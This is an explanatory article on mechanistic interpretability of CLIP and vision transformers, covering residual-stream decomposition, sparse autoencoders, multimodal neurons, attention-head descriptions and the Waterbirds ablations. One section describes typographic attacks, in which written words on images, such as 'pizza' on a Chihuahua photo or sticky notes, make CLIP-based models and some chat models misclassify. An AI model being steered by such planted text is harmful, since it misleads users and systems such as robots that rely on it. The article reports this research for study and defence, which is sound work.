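# Mechanistic interpretability of CLIP and vision transformers, 2021–2025

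## CLIP, vision transformers and what a mechanistic explanation needs

CLIP is a pair of neural networks, one for images and one for text, which OpenAI released in 2021. Each network turns its input into a vector, a long list of numbers, and training moves the vector of a picture closer to the vector of its caption. The trained pair can sort photographs into categories it was not trained on, and engineers have since built the image network into systems that segment scenes or generate pictures. The image network learned the steps that turn pixels into a vector, rather than being programmed with them, and they are encoded in tens or hundreds of millions of numerical weights. Mechanistic interpretability is the effort to work out those steps from the weights.

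### Matching pictures with captions

CLIP was trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. Its text encoder is a transformer, the kind of network behind language models. Its image encoder is either a ResNet or a vision transformer. A ResNet is a convolutional network, which passes small filters across the picture and combines their outputs over many layers. In 2021, researchers found single neurons in a ResNet version of CLIP that respond to one subject depicted in several ways. Most of the later work analyzes the vision transformer version.

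Whatever their insides, both encoders end in vectors of the same length, so that an image and a sentence can sit in one joint space. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, write the similarity of an image *I* and a text *t* as the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

$$\mathrm{sim}(I,t)=\frac{\langle M_{\text{image}}(I),\,M_{\text{text}}(t)\rangle}{\lVert M_{\text{image}}(I)\rVert\,\lVert M_{\text{text}}(t)\rVert}$$

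The numerator is the dot product of the two vectors, and dividing by the denominator removes the effect of their lengths. Two vectors that point the same way score 1, and two at right angles score 0.

Each training step uses a batch of images and their captions. A batch of four images, far smaller than a real one, contains four true pairs and twelve false ones. The step adjusts both encoders to raise the similarity of the true pairs and lower that of the false ones, which is why the method is called contrastive training. The image vector therefore has to encode more than the main object. If two captions in a batch mention a dog but only one mentions snow, encoding whether there is snow helps match each image to its caption.

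Classification then comes almost free. According to OpenAI's *CLIP*, the post that introduced the model, a user needs only to supply the names of the categories. Each name goes into a template such as "An image of a ...", the text encoder turns the sentence into a vector, and the prediction is the class whose sentence is most similar to the image. Researchers call this zero-shot classification. Take a photograph of a small brown dog and three candidate classes, with similarity scores invented for the purpose:

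| Sentence | Similarity to the photograph (invented) |
|---|---|
| An image of a Chihuahua | 0.27 |
| An image of a muffin | 0.22 |
| An image of a bicycle | 0.09 |

CLIP picks the label with the highest score, which here is "Chihuahua". Only the order of the scores matters, so a photograph of a teapot would also get one of these three labels. "Chihuahua" scores only 0.05 higher than "muffin", and an explanation of the answer should show where that difference came from.

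### From patches to a single vector

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which applies the transformer from language processing to images with as few changes as possible. Given enough training images, it matched or beat the best convolutional networks.

A transformer takes a sequence as input, so a vision transformer first splits the image into patches. A 224 × 224 pixel image split into 16 × 16 pixel patches gives 14 × 14 = 196 of them. A learned matrix maps the pixel values of each patch to a vector, and the network adds a second learned vector that depends on the patch's position. The network then treats each patch as a token, much as a language model treats a word. At the start of training, the position vectors contain no information about rows and columns, so the network has to learn which patches are neighbours.

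The model places a class token before the patch tokens. The class token starts as the same learned vector for every image, and its final state becomes the image representation. Any information about the image that reaches the output must therefore have moved from the patch tokens into the class token.

The tokens pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The first part is attention, which consists of several attention heads working in parallel. For every token, a head computes a set of weights over all the tokens, adding up to 1, and uses them to form a weighted sum of the tokens' vectors after a linear transformation. The weights settle where information comes from, and the transformation settles what gets copied. The second part is an MLP, a small two-layer network that processes each token separately, with no exchange between them. In the symbols of Gandelsman and colleagues,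 where $Z^{l}$ holds all the token vectors after layer $l$ and MSA stands for the attention part:

$$\hat Z^{l}=\mathrm{MSA}^{l}(Z^{l-1})+Z^{l-1},\qquad Z^{l}=\mathrm{MLP}^{l}(\hat Z^{l})+\hat Z^{l}$$

The plus signs matter most here. Each part adds its output to a token's existing vector instead of overwriting it, and the running total is called the residual stream.

Dosovitskiy and colleagues built three sizes of vision transformer, and later papers use the same names for them. ViT-L/16, for example, is the Large model with 16×16-pixel patches.

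| Model | Layers | Width of a token vector | MLP neurons per layer | Heads per layer | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base | 12 | 768 | 3,072 | 12 | 86 million |
| ViT-Large | 24 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 16 | 307 million |
| ViT-Huge | 32 | 1,280 | 5,120 | 16 | 632 million |

In CLIP, a last learned matrix $P$ projects the class token into the joint space. Because every layer only ever added to the stream, the end result is a plain sum:

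$$M_{\text{image}}(I)=P\,[Z^{0}]_{\text{cls}}+\sum_{l=1}^{L}P\,[\mathrm{MSA}^{l}]_{\text{cls}}+\sum_{l=1}^{L}P\,[\mathrm{MLP}^{l}]_{\text{cls}}$$

For a model with 24 layers, the formula gives 49 vectors: one for the starting class token, 24 from attention and 24 from the MLPs. It leaves out a normalisation step, which Gandelsman and colleagues treat separately. A dot product with a sum is the sum of the dot products, so the Chihuahua score splits into 49 shares. The length of the image vector does not split, but it is the same for all three class names and cannot change their order. Comparing the shares for "Chihuahua" and "muffin" layer by layer therefore measures how much each part of the network contributed to putting "Chihuahua" ahead.

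### What counts as an explanation

Heatmaps, also called saliency maps, were in use long before anyone did this. They colour the pixels to which the output is most sensitive. For the dog, a heatmap might highlight the face. That helps to check whether the classifier relies on the sofa in the background, but it doesn't show whether the classifier used the ears, the texture of the fur or the shape of the muzzle. Gandelsman and colleagues point out that heatmaps cannot show the effect of attributes without a location, such as an object's size or shape.

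A mechanistic explanation has to identify parts inside the network, describe what each part computes, and show that the output depends on them in the way described. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, a review by Sawant and Krejčí (2026), describes the work as a cycle in which researchers break the network into components, form a hypothesis about what each one does, and test the hypothesis against the model's behaviour, usually by interfering with the model. The test is necessary because a network may not use all the information it contains. For example, a simple classifier trained on a layer's activations (the numbers the layer produces for a given input) may detect information about fur that the network never uses.

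The neuron is the obvious component to start with. In an MLP, a neuron is one of the hidden units in the table above, and it produces a single number, its activation, for each token. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. If each neuron instead stood for one recognisable thing, interpretation would be slow but straightforward.

The usual explanation for neurons that respond to several unrelated features is superposition. A network must represent far more features than it has neurons, so it represents each feature as a direction in activation space instead of with a neuron of its own. A 768-dimensional space can hold only 768 mutually perpendicular directions, but vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. Features whose directions are not exactly perpendicular interfere somewhat, but this does little harm as long as few of them are present at once.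 Each neuron contributes to many directions, so it responds to a mix of features. Sawant and Krejčí add that one layer can combine both arrangements, with dedicated neurons for the most frequent or important features and superposition for the rest. Finding a neuron that responds clearly to one feature is therefore little evidence that other neurons in the layer do the same.

A circuit is a set of components and the connections between them that together produce a particular behaviour. The standard example comes from the language model GPT-2 small, which completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Researchers traced this behaviour to 26 attention heads. Some detect the repeated name, others suppress it, and others copy the remaining name to the output.

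To test such a claim, researchers use ablation. They replace a component's output with zero, or with its average over many images, and measure how much worse the model performs. Using the average is often fairer, because the rest of the network may never have received a value of zero in training. In the invented example, if ablating one attention layer lowered the Chihuahua score by 0.06 and left the other scores unchanged, the model would classify the dog as a muffin.

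What an ablation shows depends on which of a component's effects it removes. A component's direct effect is the term it adds to the sum that forms the output, and its indirect effect is what it changes by feeding later layers. An early layer that detects edges might add nothing useful to the output directly, yet every later layer could depend on it. Gandelsman and colleagues ablate only direct effects, by replacing a component's term in the sum with its average and leaving the later layers' inputs unchanged. A small drop in performance in such a test shows only that the component has little direct effect on the output. Removing a component entirely can also mislead, because other components may compensate. Sawant and Krejčí report that when researchers ablated the strongest of a group of heads that complete repeated patterns in text, weaker heads took over with almost no loss of accuracy,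 even though the strongest head had been doing the job before the ablation.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

If features are directions and not neurons, someone has to find the directions. The main tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small network trained on the activations of a larger one whose weights stay fixed. It takes an activation vector $x$ with $n$ entries and computes a much longer vector $z$, for instance 32 times as long:

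$$z=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

The first equation is the encoder. In the standard version, $\sigma$ sets negative values to zero, and each entry of $z$ gives the strength of one feature. The second equation is the decoder, which rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$, where each column is the direction for one feature. For a token vector of 768 numbers, a 32-fold expansion gives a dictionary of 24,576 features.

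With that much room, rebuilding $x$ would be easy and uninformative, so the loss also charges for every feature in use:

$$\mathcal{L}=\lVert x-\hat x\rVert_2^{2}+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second adds up the feature strengths, and the constant $\lambda$ sets its weight relative to the first. A higher $\lambda$ produces descriptions that use fewer features but miss more of the original. Sparsity is usually measured by L0, the number of features active on one token. The penalty is known to make the SAE underestimate feature strengths, and some newer designs drop it and keep only the *k* largest entries of $z$. Very wide SAEs also tend to accumulate dead features, which never activate.

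A transcoder has the same wide, sparse hidden layer as an SAE, but it takes an MLP layer's input and learns to predict that layer's output. It therefore approximates a step of the computation, whereas an SAE reconstructs the activations at one point.

### Why safety researchers turned to vision

Most of these tools were developed on language models. In March 2024, Sonia Joseph and Neel Nanda argued for extending them to other models in *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum. Joseph was a doctoral student at Mila, the AI institute in Quebec, and Nanda had developed TransformerLens, a widely used library for studying the internals of language models. They argued that new models such as Sora, Gemini and Claude 3 worked with images or video, while interpretability research on anything other than text lagged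 behind. If advanced AI is going to be multimodal, safety work that covers only language will miss part of it.

The post announced Prisma, a software toolkit for vision models, and reported some early findings. One demonstration took a vision transformer trained to give each image a single label and applied its final classifier to every patch separately. For a photograph of a cat sitting in a toilet, the classifier labelled the cat patches as cat and the toilet patches as toilet, although the model had been trained only on whole-image labels. Another demonstration overwrote the output of a single attention head at the class token, which changed the prediction for one image from tabby cat to Border collie. The post lists as an open problem whether the head does the same for other pictures of cats and dogs.

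The first objection in the comments was to the word "crucial". The commenter wrote that mechanistic interpretability had not yet done anything useful in any domain, and asked why it was crucial to branch out. They compared the situation to fusion power, where plants will one day have to be built in many countries but the main obstacle is getting one to work at all. They also asked why a method that solved the problem for language would fail for images. A sanity check on other modalities seemed sensible to them, and vision a reasonable way to diversify research, but they saw no case for greater urgency.

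Joseph replied that she mostly agreed and might present the project differently, but she did not give up the larger point. She suggested to another commenter that vision might be the more general case and language the special one, because people have already divided language into units they understand. That commenter had offered perhaps the best argument for the programme, which is that researchers studying text are tempted to look only for concepts that already have names, and studying images, which are full of unnamed structure, might correct this. However, the commenter was thinking mainly of models that generate or reconstruct images, and CLIP does neither. *Bridging the VLM and mech interp communities for multimodal interpretability*, a later post from the Prisma project, is blunter and describes its author as "pretty bearish" on putting language models first.

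The original post also lists what does not carry over from language models. Each word in a language model can attend only to earlier ones, while every patch in a vision transformer can attend to every other, so it is harder to tell which way information flows. Vision transformers also have no next word to predict and no fixed vocabulary, so a yellow patch on a goldfinch could stand for "yellow", "wing", "goldfinch" or "bird". In *Foundations in Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk on models that combine language and vision, Rudman points out a more practical obstacle, which is that causal tests need a corrupted version of the input to compare with the original. In a sentence one can swap "Mary" for "Anne", but the equivalent for a photograph is much less clear.

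The objector looks largely right on the narrow question. The residual sum, ablation and the SAE need little or no change to work on images, and the differences that Joseph and Nanda list make some analyses harder but don't require a new kind of science. The most serious difference is the missing vocabulary, but CLIP has an advantage over other vision models here because its text encoder can place any sentence in the same space as the image vector and its 49 parts. Joseph and Nanda also mention a hunch, which they call unproven, that training on captions makes CLIP easier to interpret than an ordinary vision transformer. The ordinary model in their demonstrations could use only the 1,000 class names of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and it labelled the children in one picture "abaya".

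## Neurons that respond to both pictures and written words

In March 2021, two months after OpenAI announced CLIP, Goh, Olah and colleagues at the company reported in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* that some neurons in CLIP's image encoder respond to a subject however it is depicted. One activates strongly for photographs of Spider-Man in costume, comic-book drawings of him, and a picture of the word "spider". The researchers call these multimodal neurons. The model learned to read words in pictures from pixels, and its text encoder plays no part in the neuron's response.

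CLIP neurons that respond to both pictures and written words have been compared to cells in the human brain. In 2005, researchers recording from single cells in human brains found one that responded to photographs of Halle Berry, sketches of her and her written name. Earlier vision models had nothing quite like it. For example, a face neuron in Inception v1, an older convolutional network, responds to photographed faces but hardly at all to drawn faces or text.

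The model that Goh and colleagues studied most, RN50-x4, is a ResNet, not a vision transformer. A "neuron" here is one filter in the last convolutional layer, which is different from an MLP neuron in a vision transformer. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt later produced text descriptions of the MLP neurons in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*.

CLIP's multimodal neurons are less selective than a "grandmother neuron", a hypothetical brain cell that responds only to your grandmother. The neuron for Barack Obama, for example, also responds, more weakly, to Michelle Obama. Multimodal neurons also differ from polysemantic neurons, which respond to unrelated things. One neuron in Inception v1 responds to both cars and cats' heads, whereas a multimodal neuron responds to the same subject in different forms, such as a photograph and a drawing of Spider-Man. Goh and colleagues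 prefer to compare multimodal neurons to the topics found in word embeddings, which are vectors for words, arranged so that related words lie close together. The neurons group things in a similar way, but a word embedding starts from words, while CLIP's image encoder has to get from pixels to the topic.

### Working out what a neuron responds to

The simplest way to find what a neuron responds to is to run a large set of images through the model and look at the ones that activate the neuron most. But the same objects often appear together in photographs. If every top image shows a man at a lectern with a flag behind him, the neuron might respond to the man, the lectern or the flag.

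Feature visualization does without photographs. It starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels in the direction that raises the neuron's activation, until the result is an artificial image that excites the neuron strongly. With a multimodal neuron this tends to go wrong, because the procedure either blends a face, a logo and some lettering into a mess or shows only one of them. Goh and colleagues' remedy was faceted feature visualization, which steers the image toward a chosen theme, such as faces or text. They first train a linear classifier on an early layer to tell images of that theme from ordinary ones. Then they look for the image $x$ that maximizes

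$$f(g(x)) + w^{\top}\big(g(x)\odot\nabla f(g(x))\big)$$

Here $g(x)$ is the early layer's activations, $f$ is the rest of the network up to the neuron, and $w$ is the classifier's weights. The first term is ordinary feature visualization. In the second, the product in brackets estimates how much each early activation contributes to the neuron, and $w$ rewards the contributions that look like the theme. Rewarding the theme directly, with $w^{\top}g(x)$, gave much worse pictures, probably because it also rewards parts of a face that don't affect the neuron. Even a good face image shows only which face would excite the neuron, not how often faces excite it in real photographs.

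To test reading, the team rendered English words as images and recorded which ones activated each neuron most. All of these methods focus on the strongest activations, but most of a neuron's activations are far below its maximum. So for a few neurons, the researchers divided the whole range of activations into equal steps, sampled images from each step, and had a person sort them into categories without seeing the activations. This measures how reliably an activation of a given strength indicates, say, Donald Trump. It cannot measure how many pictures of Trump fail to activate the neuron, because those would be too rare to find among the enormous number of images with activations near zero.

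### Spider-Man, Donald Trump and the Philippines

How common are neurons that a person can make sense of? The team classified a sample of 50 from the last convolutional layer:

| Judgement | Share of the 50 neurons |
|---|---|
| Interpretable | 76% |
| Polysemantic, with interpretable facets | 18% |
| Not yet interpretable | 6% |

The sample was small, so the 95% confidence interval for the first figure runs from 64% to 88%. The judges were also the people proposing the idea, and they counted a neuron as "interpretable" if they could find a description that fitted it. This is a weaker test than predicting the neuron's response to a new image.

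The team studied the Trump neuron much more closely. It is the only neuron for a particular person that they found in every CLIP model they examined. They labelled about 650 images for it, and more than 90% of those with activations above 30 standard deviations were related to Trump. These included photographs, caricatures, effigies and "Make America Great Again" hats. But the neuron also fires for Mike Pence and Steve Bannon, and its activation is strongly negative for rainbow flags and photographs of Martin Luther King Jr.

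Goh and colleagues interpret the Trump neuron's response to Pence as part of how CLIP represents Pence, rather than as an error by a detector for one man. Most people whom CLIP recognises have no neuron of their own, and the model represents them by combining several. On this interpretation, the name "Trump neuron" fits the neuron's strongest activations but is misleading about its weaker ones. The same is true of a neuron that the team associated with East Africa. Its strongest activations come from flags, country names and similar national symbols, but its medium ones, which are far more common, seem to be mostly about ethnicity. Looking only at the top images would miss this link to ethnicity.

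Region neurons respond to place names, buildings, clothing and faces, and many also respond to the right part of an unlabelled world map. For 64 neurons in RN50-x4 (2.5% of the layer), the five most activating words were all geographic terms. The team estimates that about 4% of neurons are region neurons, or perhaps 8% on a looser definition. The regions that have neurons vary between models. Every model had an Australia neuron, but some had none for the United Kingdom.

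"Conjoined" neurons are harder to fit into the scheme. One responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip. It looks polysemantic because these share no meaning, but they all begin with "Phil", which makes pure chance a less plausible explanation. Goh and colleagues suggest that such neurons may be left over from early in training, when the model couldn't yet tell the words apart, or may be an efficient way of packing concepts together. They don't rule out coincidence, and some odd pairings are bound to turn up among thousands of neurons (they also list an Actor/Velociraptor neuron).

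Some associations are ugly. One neuron responds to images of the words "terrorism" and "attack" and also to "Islam" and "Muslim". OpenAI's announcement of the research describes an "immigration" neuron that responds to Latin America, and another that fires for both dark-skinned people and gorillas. The association between terrorism and Islam also appears in the model's whole response to images of words. After the researchers subtracted the average response over 10,000 words, "Terrorist" had a cosine similarity of 0.52 with "Muslims", the highest for any word not containing "terror". A neuron with a bad association is a good reason to check the model's output for bias, but does not prove that the output is biased.

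A catalogue of individual neurons will also miss some of what CLIP represents. CLIP can often tell that a photograph was taken in San Francisco, and sometimes in which neighbourhood, but OpenAI's researchers could not find a San Francisco neuron or a simple combination such as "California" plus "city". They suspected that the information was encoded as a direction across many neurons, or in some more complicated way.

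There is better evidence that the model's output depends on the neurons the researchers did find. A classifier that used only three neurons per ImageNet class, on average, had the right class among its top five guesses 56.4% of the time. That is poor by modern standards, but remarkably good for so few neurons. The researchers also worked out which image neurons contribute to words for emotions, and got sums such as "surprised" = celebration + shock. To check these, they artificially raised the activation of the top neuron in each sum while the model processed a blank image. The score for the emotion word went up, as predicted.

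### Typographic attacks

If a neuron responds both to a thing and to its written name, writing that name on something else should confuse the model. When Goh and colleagues put handwritten labels on household objects, CLIP often classified the label instead of the object. This is called a typographic attack, and someone can carry it out with pen and paper, without access to the model.

For a larger test they printed a word at the same eight places on each image. A photograph of a Chihuahua, to which the model had given a 17.5% probability of being a Chihuahua, became a pizza with 83.7% probability once the word "pizza" was on it. They then ran each attack on 1,000 ImageNet images, using a linear classifier trained on CLIP's activations, and counted a success when the target class came out on top. Images that the classifier had already assigned to the target did not count. Four of the attacks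 show the range:

| Text on the image | Target class | Pixels changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "trash" | waste container | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| "shark" | great white shark | 8.33% | 62.2% |
| "meow" | Siamese cat | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| three dollar signs | piggy bank | 6.99% | 36.4% |

The article's text gives a best success rate of 97%, but the highest rate in its table is 95.4%, so the lower number is the one to use.

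Inspecting neurons led the team to some of the text attacks, but not all of them. According to the article's credits, Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, noticed that the model was learning to read, and he proposed the attacks after the team discovered that it was using text to classify images. The team found the "shark" attack by trying short class names, which required no knowledge of individual neurons. They chose dollar signs, which don't name the target, because a neuron for piggy banks also responded to "price", "cheap" and "$". They found "trash" and "meow" by inspecting neurons too. These attacks worked, but their success rates can't show that one neuron was responsible, because writing on an image changes the activation of every neuron that responds to the writing.

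*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) found that the weakness persists. It tested models on 1,162 photographs of objects next to sticky notes bearing an unrelated handwritten word, and had them choose between the object and the word. RN50-x4, a ResNet, chose the object 98.19% of the time when the writing was covered up, but only 32.90% when it was visible, well below the 50% expected by chance. OpenAI's ViT-L/14, a vision transformer, fell from 99.14% to 40.14%. This shows that vision transformers also connect written words with things, but not that they do so through multimodal neurons.

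Across 99 models of this type, the average drop was 26 percentage points, and the training data made a large difference. Versions of ViT-B/16 that one team trained on different datasets scored from 68.39% to 91.82% on the attacked images. Among chat models that accept images, GPT-4o lost under 3 points, while a small LLaVA model built on one of OpenAI's CLIP encoders lost almost 59. Telling the chat models not to be fooled by typographic attacks barely helped. Other researchers have since tried to block the attacks by suppressing sparse features, and *Not What You Asked For* (2026) examines the threat to household robots, using stickers instead of sticky notes.

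### Is the neuron a good unit?

Goh and colleagues chose neurons they could explain. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, sampled units at random and tested whether other people could predict what activated them. They compared nine models, using 84 units from each in the main experiment. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it least, then chose which of two new images would activate it more, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Thirty people judged each unit, and 76,000 answers passed quality checks.

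With natural photographs as the examples, all nine models scored around 80%. Most differences between them were not statistically significant, and none of the newer models beat GoogLeNet, a network from almost a decade earlier. The two CLIP models, a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B, were no easier to understand than the others, although they had learned from 400 million image-text pairs instead of about a million labelled ImageNet pictures. In both CLIP models, however, units in later layers were clearly easier to understand than units in earlier ones, a difference that was much smaller in the same architectures trained on ImageNet. Goh and colleagues had taken their sample of 50 from the last convolutional layer, so their 76% probably overstates how easy the network as a whole is to understand.

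Synthetic images from feature visualization helped participants less than natural photographs did, in every model where the researchers tried both. (They left out the vision transformers, for which they found no method they trusted.)

The 80% accuracy depended on taking the two new images in the standard task from the very ends of the unit's range. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the experiment on ResNet-50 and CLIP ResNet-50 with less extreme images, and accuracy fell sharply even when the strongly activating image came from the 99th percentile, which is still very high. With synthetic examples, it fell almost to chance. They argue that the harder task is fair because activations taper off smoothly, with no separate peak that might indicate a second kind of behaviour. The East Africa neuron is a reason to doubt this argument, since what it responds to changes between medium and strong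 activations. But such changes are also a problem for using neurons as units of explanation, because they make a description based on a neuron's top images incomplete.

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) exposed a flaw in the test by replacing the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the range. These contain almost no information about the unit, so participants should have scored 50%. They scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, ViT-B/32, apparently by working out what the unit did *not* respond to. ResNet-50's original 83% is 23 points above its baseline and the transformer's 80% is about 27 points above, which reverses their ranking. The small differences between models in the 2023 study therefore mean little. The flaw does not undermine the collapse on harder images, because a baseline above 50% would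 mean that participants understood the units even less than their scores suggest.

Colin and colleagues also ran a new study of six vision transformers, using features from sparse autoencoders instead of neurons. Participants saw examples of a feature and clicked where they expected it to appear in a new image. Their clicks were scored on a scale where chance is 50. CLIP scored 79.7, against 86 for an ordinary classifier of the same size, and people's written descriptions of its features also agreed less. This counts against Joseph and Nanda's hunch that training on captions makes CLIP easier to interpret, though the study examined only the final layer's output. Studies like these are expensive. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) offers an automatic score that correlates well with human results.

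The work above measures whether people understand a unit, not whether the model depends on it. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2023) tested that dependence in a model quite unlike CLIP. The model combined GPT-J, a language model trained only on text, with an image encoder trained without any language. A single linear layer, trained on captioned images, passed the encoder's output to GPT-J, whose weights stayed fixed. The combined model can write captions.

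The translation from image to words happens deeper in the model than the linear layer. When the researchers matched the linear layer's output to the nearest words, those words fitted the image no better than random ones. To find where the translation happens, they multiplied each MLP neuron's activation by the gradient of the caption word's score, which gives a rough estimate of how much the neuron contributes to that word. They then read off which words the neuron's output weights promote. One neuron in layer 14 is active on image patches that show horses, and promotes "horses", "racing" and "ponies". So neurons that link pictures to words can arise without the joint training that CLIP had, although here the linear layer did learn from captions.

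Ablating the 6,400 highest-scoring neurons, about 1.4% of GPT-J's roughly 459,000 MLP neurons, cut the probability of the caption word by 80% on average. Ablating the same number of random neurons from the same layers did almost nothing. The effect is concentrated, but it still involves thousands of neurons for a single word, and only about half of the high-scoring neurons promoted lists made up mostly of recognisable English words.

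## What each attention head, image patch and neuron contributes

A neuron's activation shows what the neuron responds to, but not what it adds to CLIP's final image vector. In October 2023, Gandelsman and colleagues worked out how much of that vector came from each attention head and each image patch.

### Splitting the sum into heads and patches

For a vision transformer with 24 layers, the sum in the first section had 49 terms, 24 of them from attention layers. Each attention term is itself a sum, because a layer adds up the outputs of its heads, and a head adds up what it copies from the tokens. Through head $h$ of layer $l$, token $i$ contributes

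$$c_{i,l,h}=P\,\alpha_i^{l,h}\,W_{VO}^{l,h}\,z_i^{l-1}$$

Here $z_i^{l-1}$ is the token's vector as it enters the layer, $\alpha_i^{l,h}$ is the attention weight from the class token to that token, $W_{VO}^{l,h}$ is the matrix the head applies to the token's vector, and $P$ is the projection into the joint space. A ViT-L with 14-pixel patches has 256 patches plus the class token, so each image produces 24 layers × 16 heads × 257 tokens = 98,688 such vectors. Summing them over tokens gives one vector per head, and summing them over layers and heads gives one per patch.

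Layer normalisation complicates this decomposition. Before applying $P$, CLIP subtracts the mean of the class token's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and scales and shifts the result by learned amounts. The standard deviation depends on the whole vector, so the output no longer splits into a separate term for each component. Gandelsman and colleagues record the mean and standard deviation while the model processes the image, then treat both as constants. They fold the scaling into $P$ and divide the leftover constant equally among the contributions. The sum is exact for that image, but an ablation based on it ignores how removing a component would change the mean and standard deviation.

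$P$ has been applied to every contribution, so a contribution's dot product with a text vector is its share of that text's score, as it was for whole layers. It is less certain that a large share means the head detects what the text describes, because training matched captions only with complete image vectors, not with the outputs of individual heads.

Suppose someone pastes a woodpecker onto a picture of a lake, and the model has just two heads, one for the bird's shape and one for the background. With invented numbers:

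| Contribution to the score | "landbird" | "waterbird" |
|---|---|---|
| Shape head | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| Background head | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| Total | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Total with the background head averaged out | 0.23 | 0.18 |

The model predicts "waterbird". Averaged over many photographs, the background head contributes 0.09 to each class's score. Replacing the head's output with that average changes the prediction to "landbird", even though the shape head's output stays the same.

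### The last four attention layers

The experiments used OpenCLIP models, which are open versions of CLIP trained on LAION-2B, a public collection of image-text pairs. Gandelsman and colleagues first replaced the direct effects of all the MLPs at once with their averages over ImageNet's validation images. Zero-shot accuracy fell from 75.25% to 74.12% for ViT-L-14, from 77.95% to 76.30% for ViT-H-14, and from 70.22% to 67.04% for ViT-B-16. Averaging out all the attention layers before the last four also made little difference, but accuracy dropped drastically when they averaged out the last four as well.

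Nearly all of the direct effect comes from four late attention layers, which in ViT-L contain 64 heads, few enough to examine one by one. The MLPs still matter indirectly, because these heads take as input what the MLPs have added to the residual stream.

### Describing heads with TextSpan

TextSpan, Gandelsman and colleagues' algorithm for describing an attention head, takes a pool of candidate sentences and the head's contributions for many images. The researchers used ChatGPT to write the pool of 3,498 general image descriptions, and prompted it for more of the kinds they saw appearing, such as colours and letters.

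TextSpan computes the dot product of each sentence's vector with the head's contribution to every image, and measures how much the result varies between images. A sentence that scores the same for every image doesn't help describe what the head distinguishes, even if the score is high. The sentence with the most variance becomes the head's first description. TextSpan then removes that sentence's direction from the head's contributions and from all the other sentence vectors, and searches again in what remains. Otherwise, a sentence about snow might be followed by ten more about snow. The procedure is greedy, meaning it never revises an earlier choice. *ResiDual Transformer Alignment with Spectral Decomposition* (Basile, Maiorca and colleagues, 2024) showed that TextSpan is a slightly modified version of simultaneous orthogonal matching pursuit, an established signal-processing method.

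To check how much the descriptions capture, Gandelsman and colleagues reduced each of the 64 heads in ViT-L to the part of its output that lies along its 60 descriptions, and averaged out everything else in the model. Accuracy was 72.77%, against 75.25% for the full model. This small drop is weak evidence for the descriptions, because each head works with only 64 numbers per token (the width of 1,024 divided among 16 heads). Its contributions therefore vary in about 64 dimensions, and 60 directions cover most of those regardless of what they describe. The stronger evidence is that the sentences preserved more accuracy than random vectors or single common words at every set size tested, from 10 to 60 per head.

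Some heads get strikingly uniform descriptions:

| Head in ViT-L | Role | Some of its top descriptions, shortened |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 22, head 1 | Shapes | semicircular arch, isosceles triangle, oval |
| Layer 21, head 11 | Geographic location | Arizona desert, Alberta, Rio de Janeiro |
| Layer 22, head 8 | Letters | the letters V, F and D |
| Layer 23, head 10 | Counting | six subjects, four people, the number 3 |
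| Layer 21, head 5 | None obvious | inquisitive expression, big object, burst of motion |

The descriptions of the counting head cover both quantities of things and written numbers, which is similar to the multimodal neurons in the ResNet. Researchers can also search for images by comparing the output of a single head. A colour head finds images with similar colours, and the counting head, given a picture of two objects, finds other pictures of two objects.

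### Patches and segmentation

Grouping the contributions by patch instead of by head gives a heatmap for any sentence, with each patch coloured by its share of the score. Gandelsman and colleagues applied a threshold to turn these heatmaps into outlines, then compared them with hand-drawn outlines of the main object in 4,276 ImageNet pictures. The usual measure is mIoU, which divides the area where the predicted and true regions overlap by the total area they cover, and averages the result. Their method scored 54.50, against 47.47 for the best earlier method, and also led on the other two measures they used.

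The outlines show that the contributions are in roughly the right place. This was not guaranteed, because by the last four layers a patch's token has taken in information from many other patches, so its contribution need not come from the pixels it started with. A model could classify an image of a dog correctly while keeping its information about the dog in the token for a patch of sofa.

### Waterbirds

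If some heads specialise in location, averaging them out should make a model less dependent on backgrounds. This can be tested on Waterbirds, a dataset also used in later work on sparse features. Its makers cut waterbirds and landbirds out of photographs and pasted each kind onto pictures of both land and water. A model that uses the background as a shortcut does badly on waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. Results are reported as worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on whichever of the four combinations of bird and background the model handles worst.

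Gandelsman and colleagues assigned roles to the heads by hand from their TextSpan descriptions, and averaged out the direct effects of all the location heads. For comparison, they averaged out ten random heads, five times over, and kept the best result:

| Worst-group accuracy (%) | ViT-B-16 | ViT-L-14 | ViT-H-14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ablation | 45.6 | 47.7 | 37.2 |
| Best of five random ablations | 52.3 | 57.7 | 37.0 |
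| Location heads averaged out | 57.5 | 72.9 | 43.3 |

ViT-L's headline gain was 25 points, but a lucky random choice of heads gave 10, which leaves about 15 for the heads' roles to explain. The results for separate groups make that explanation fairly convincing. Accuracy rose from 47.7% to 72.9% for landbirds on water and from 66.2% to 77.8% for waterbirds on land, but changed by a point or less for landbirds on land and waterbirds on water.

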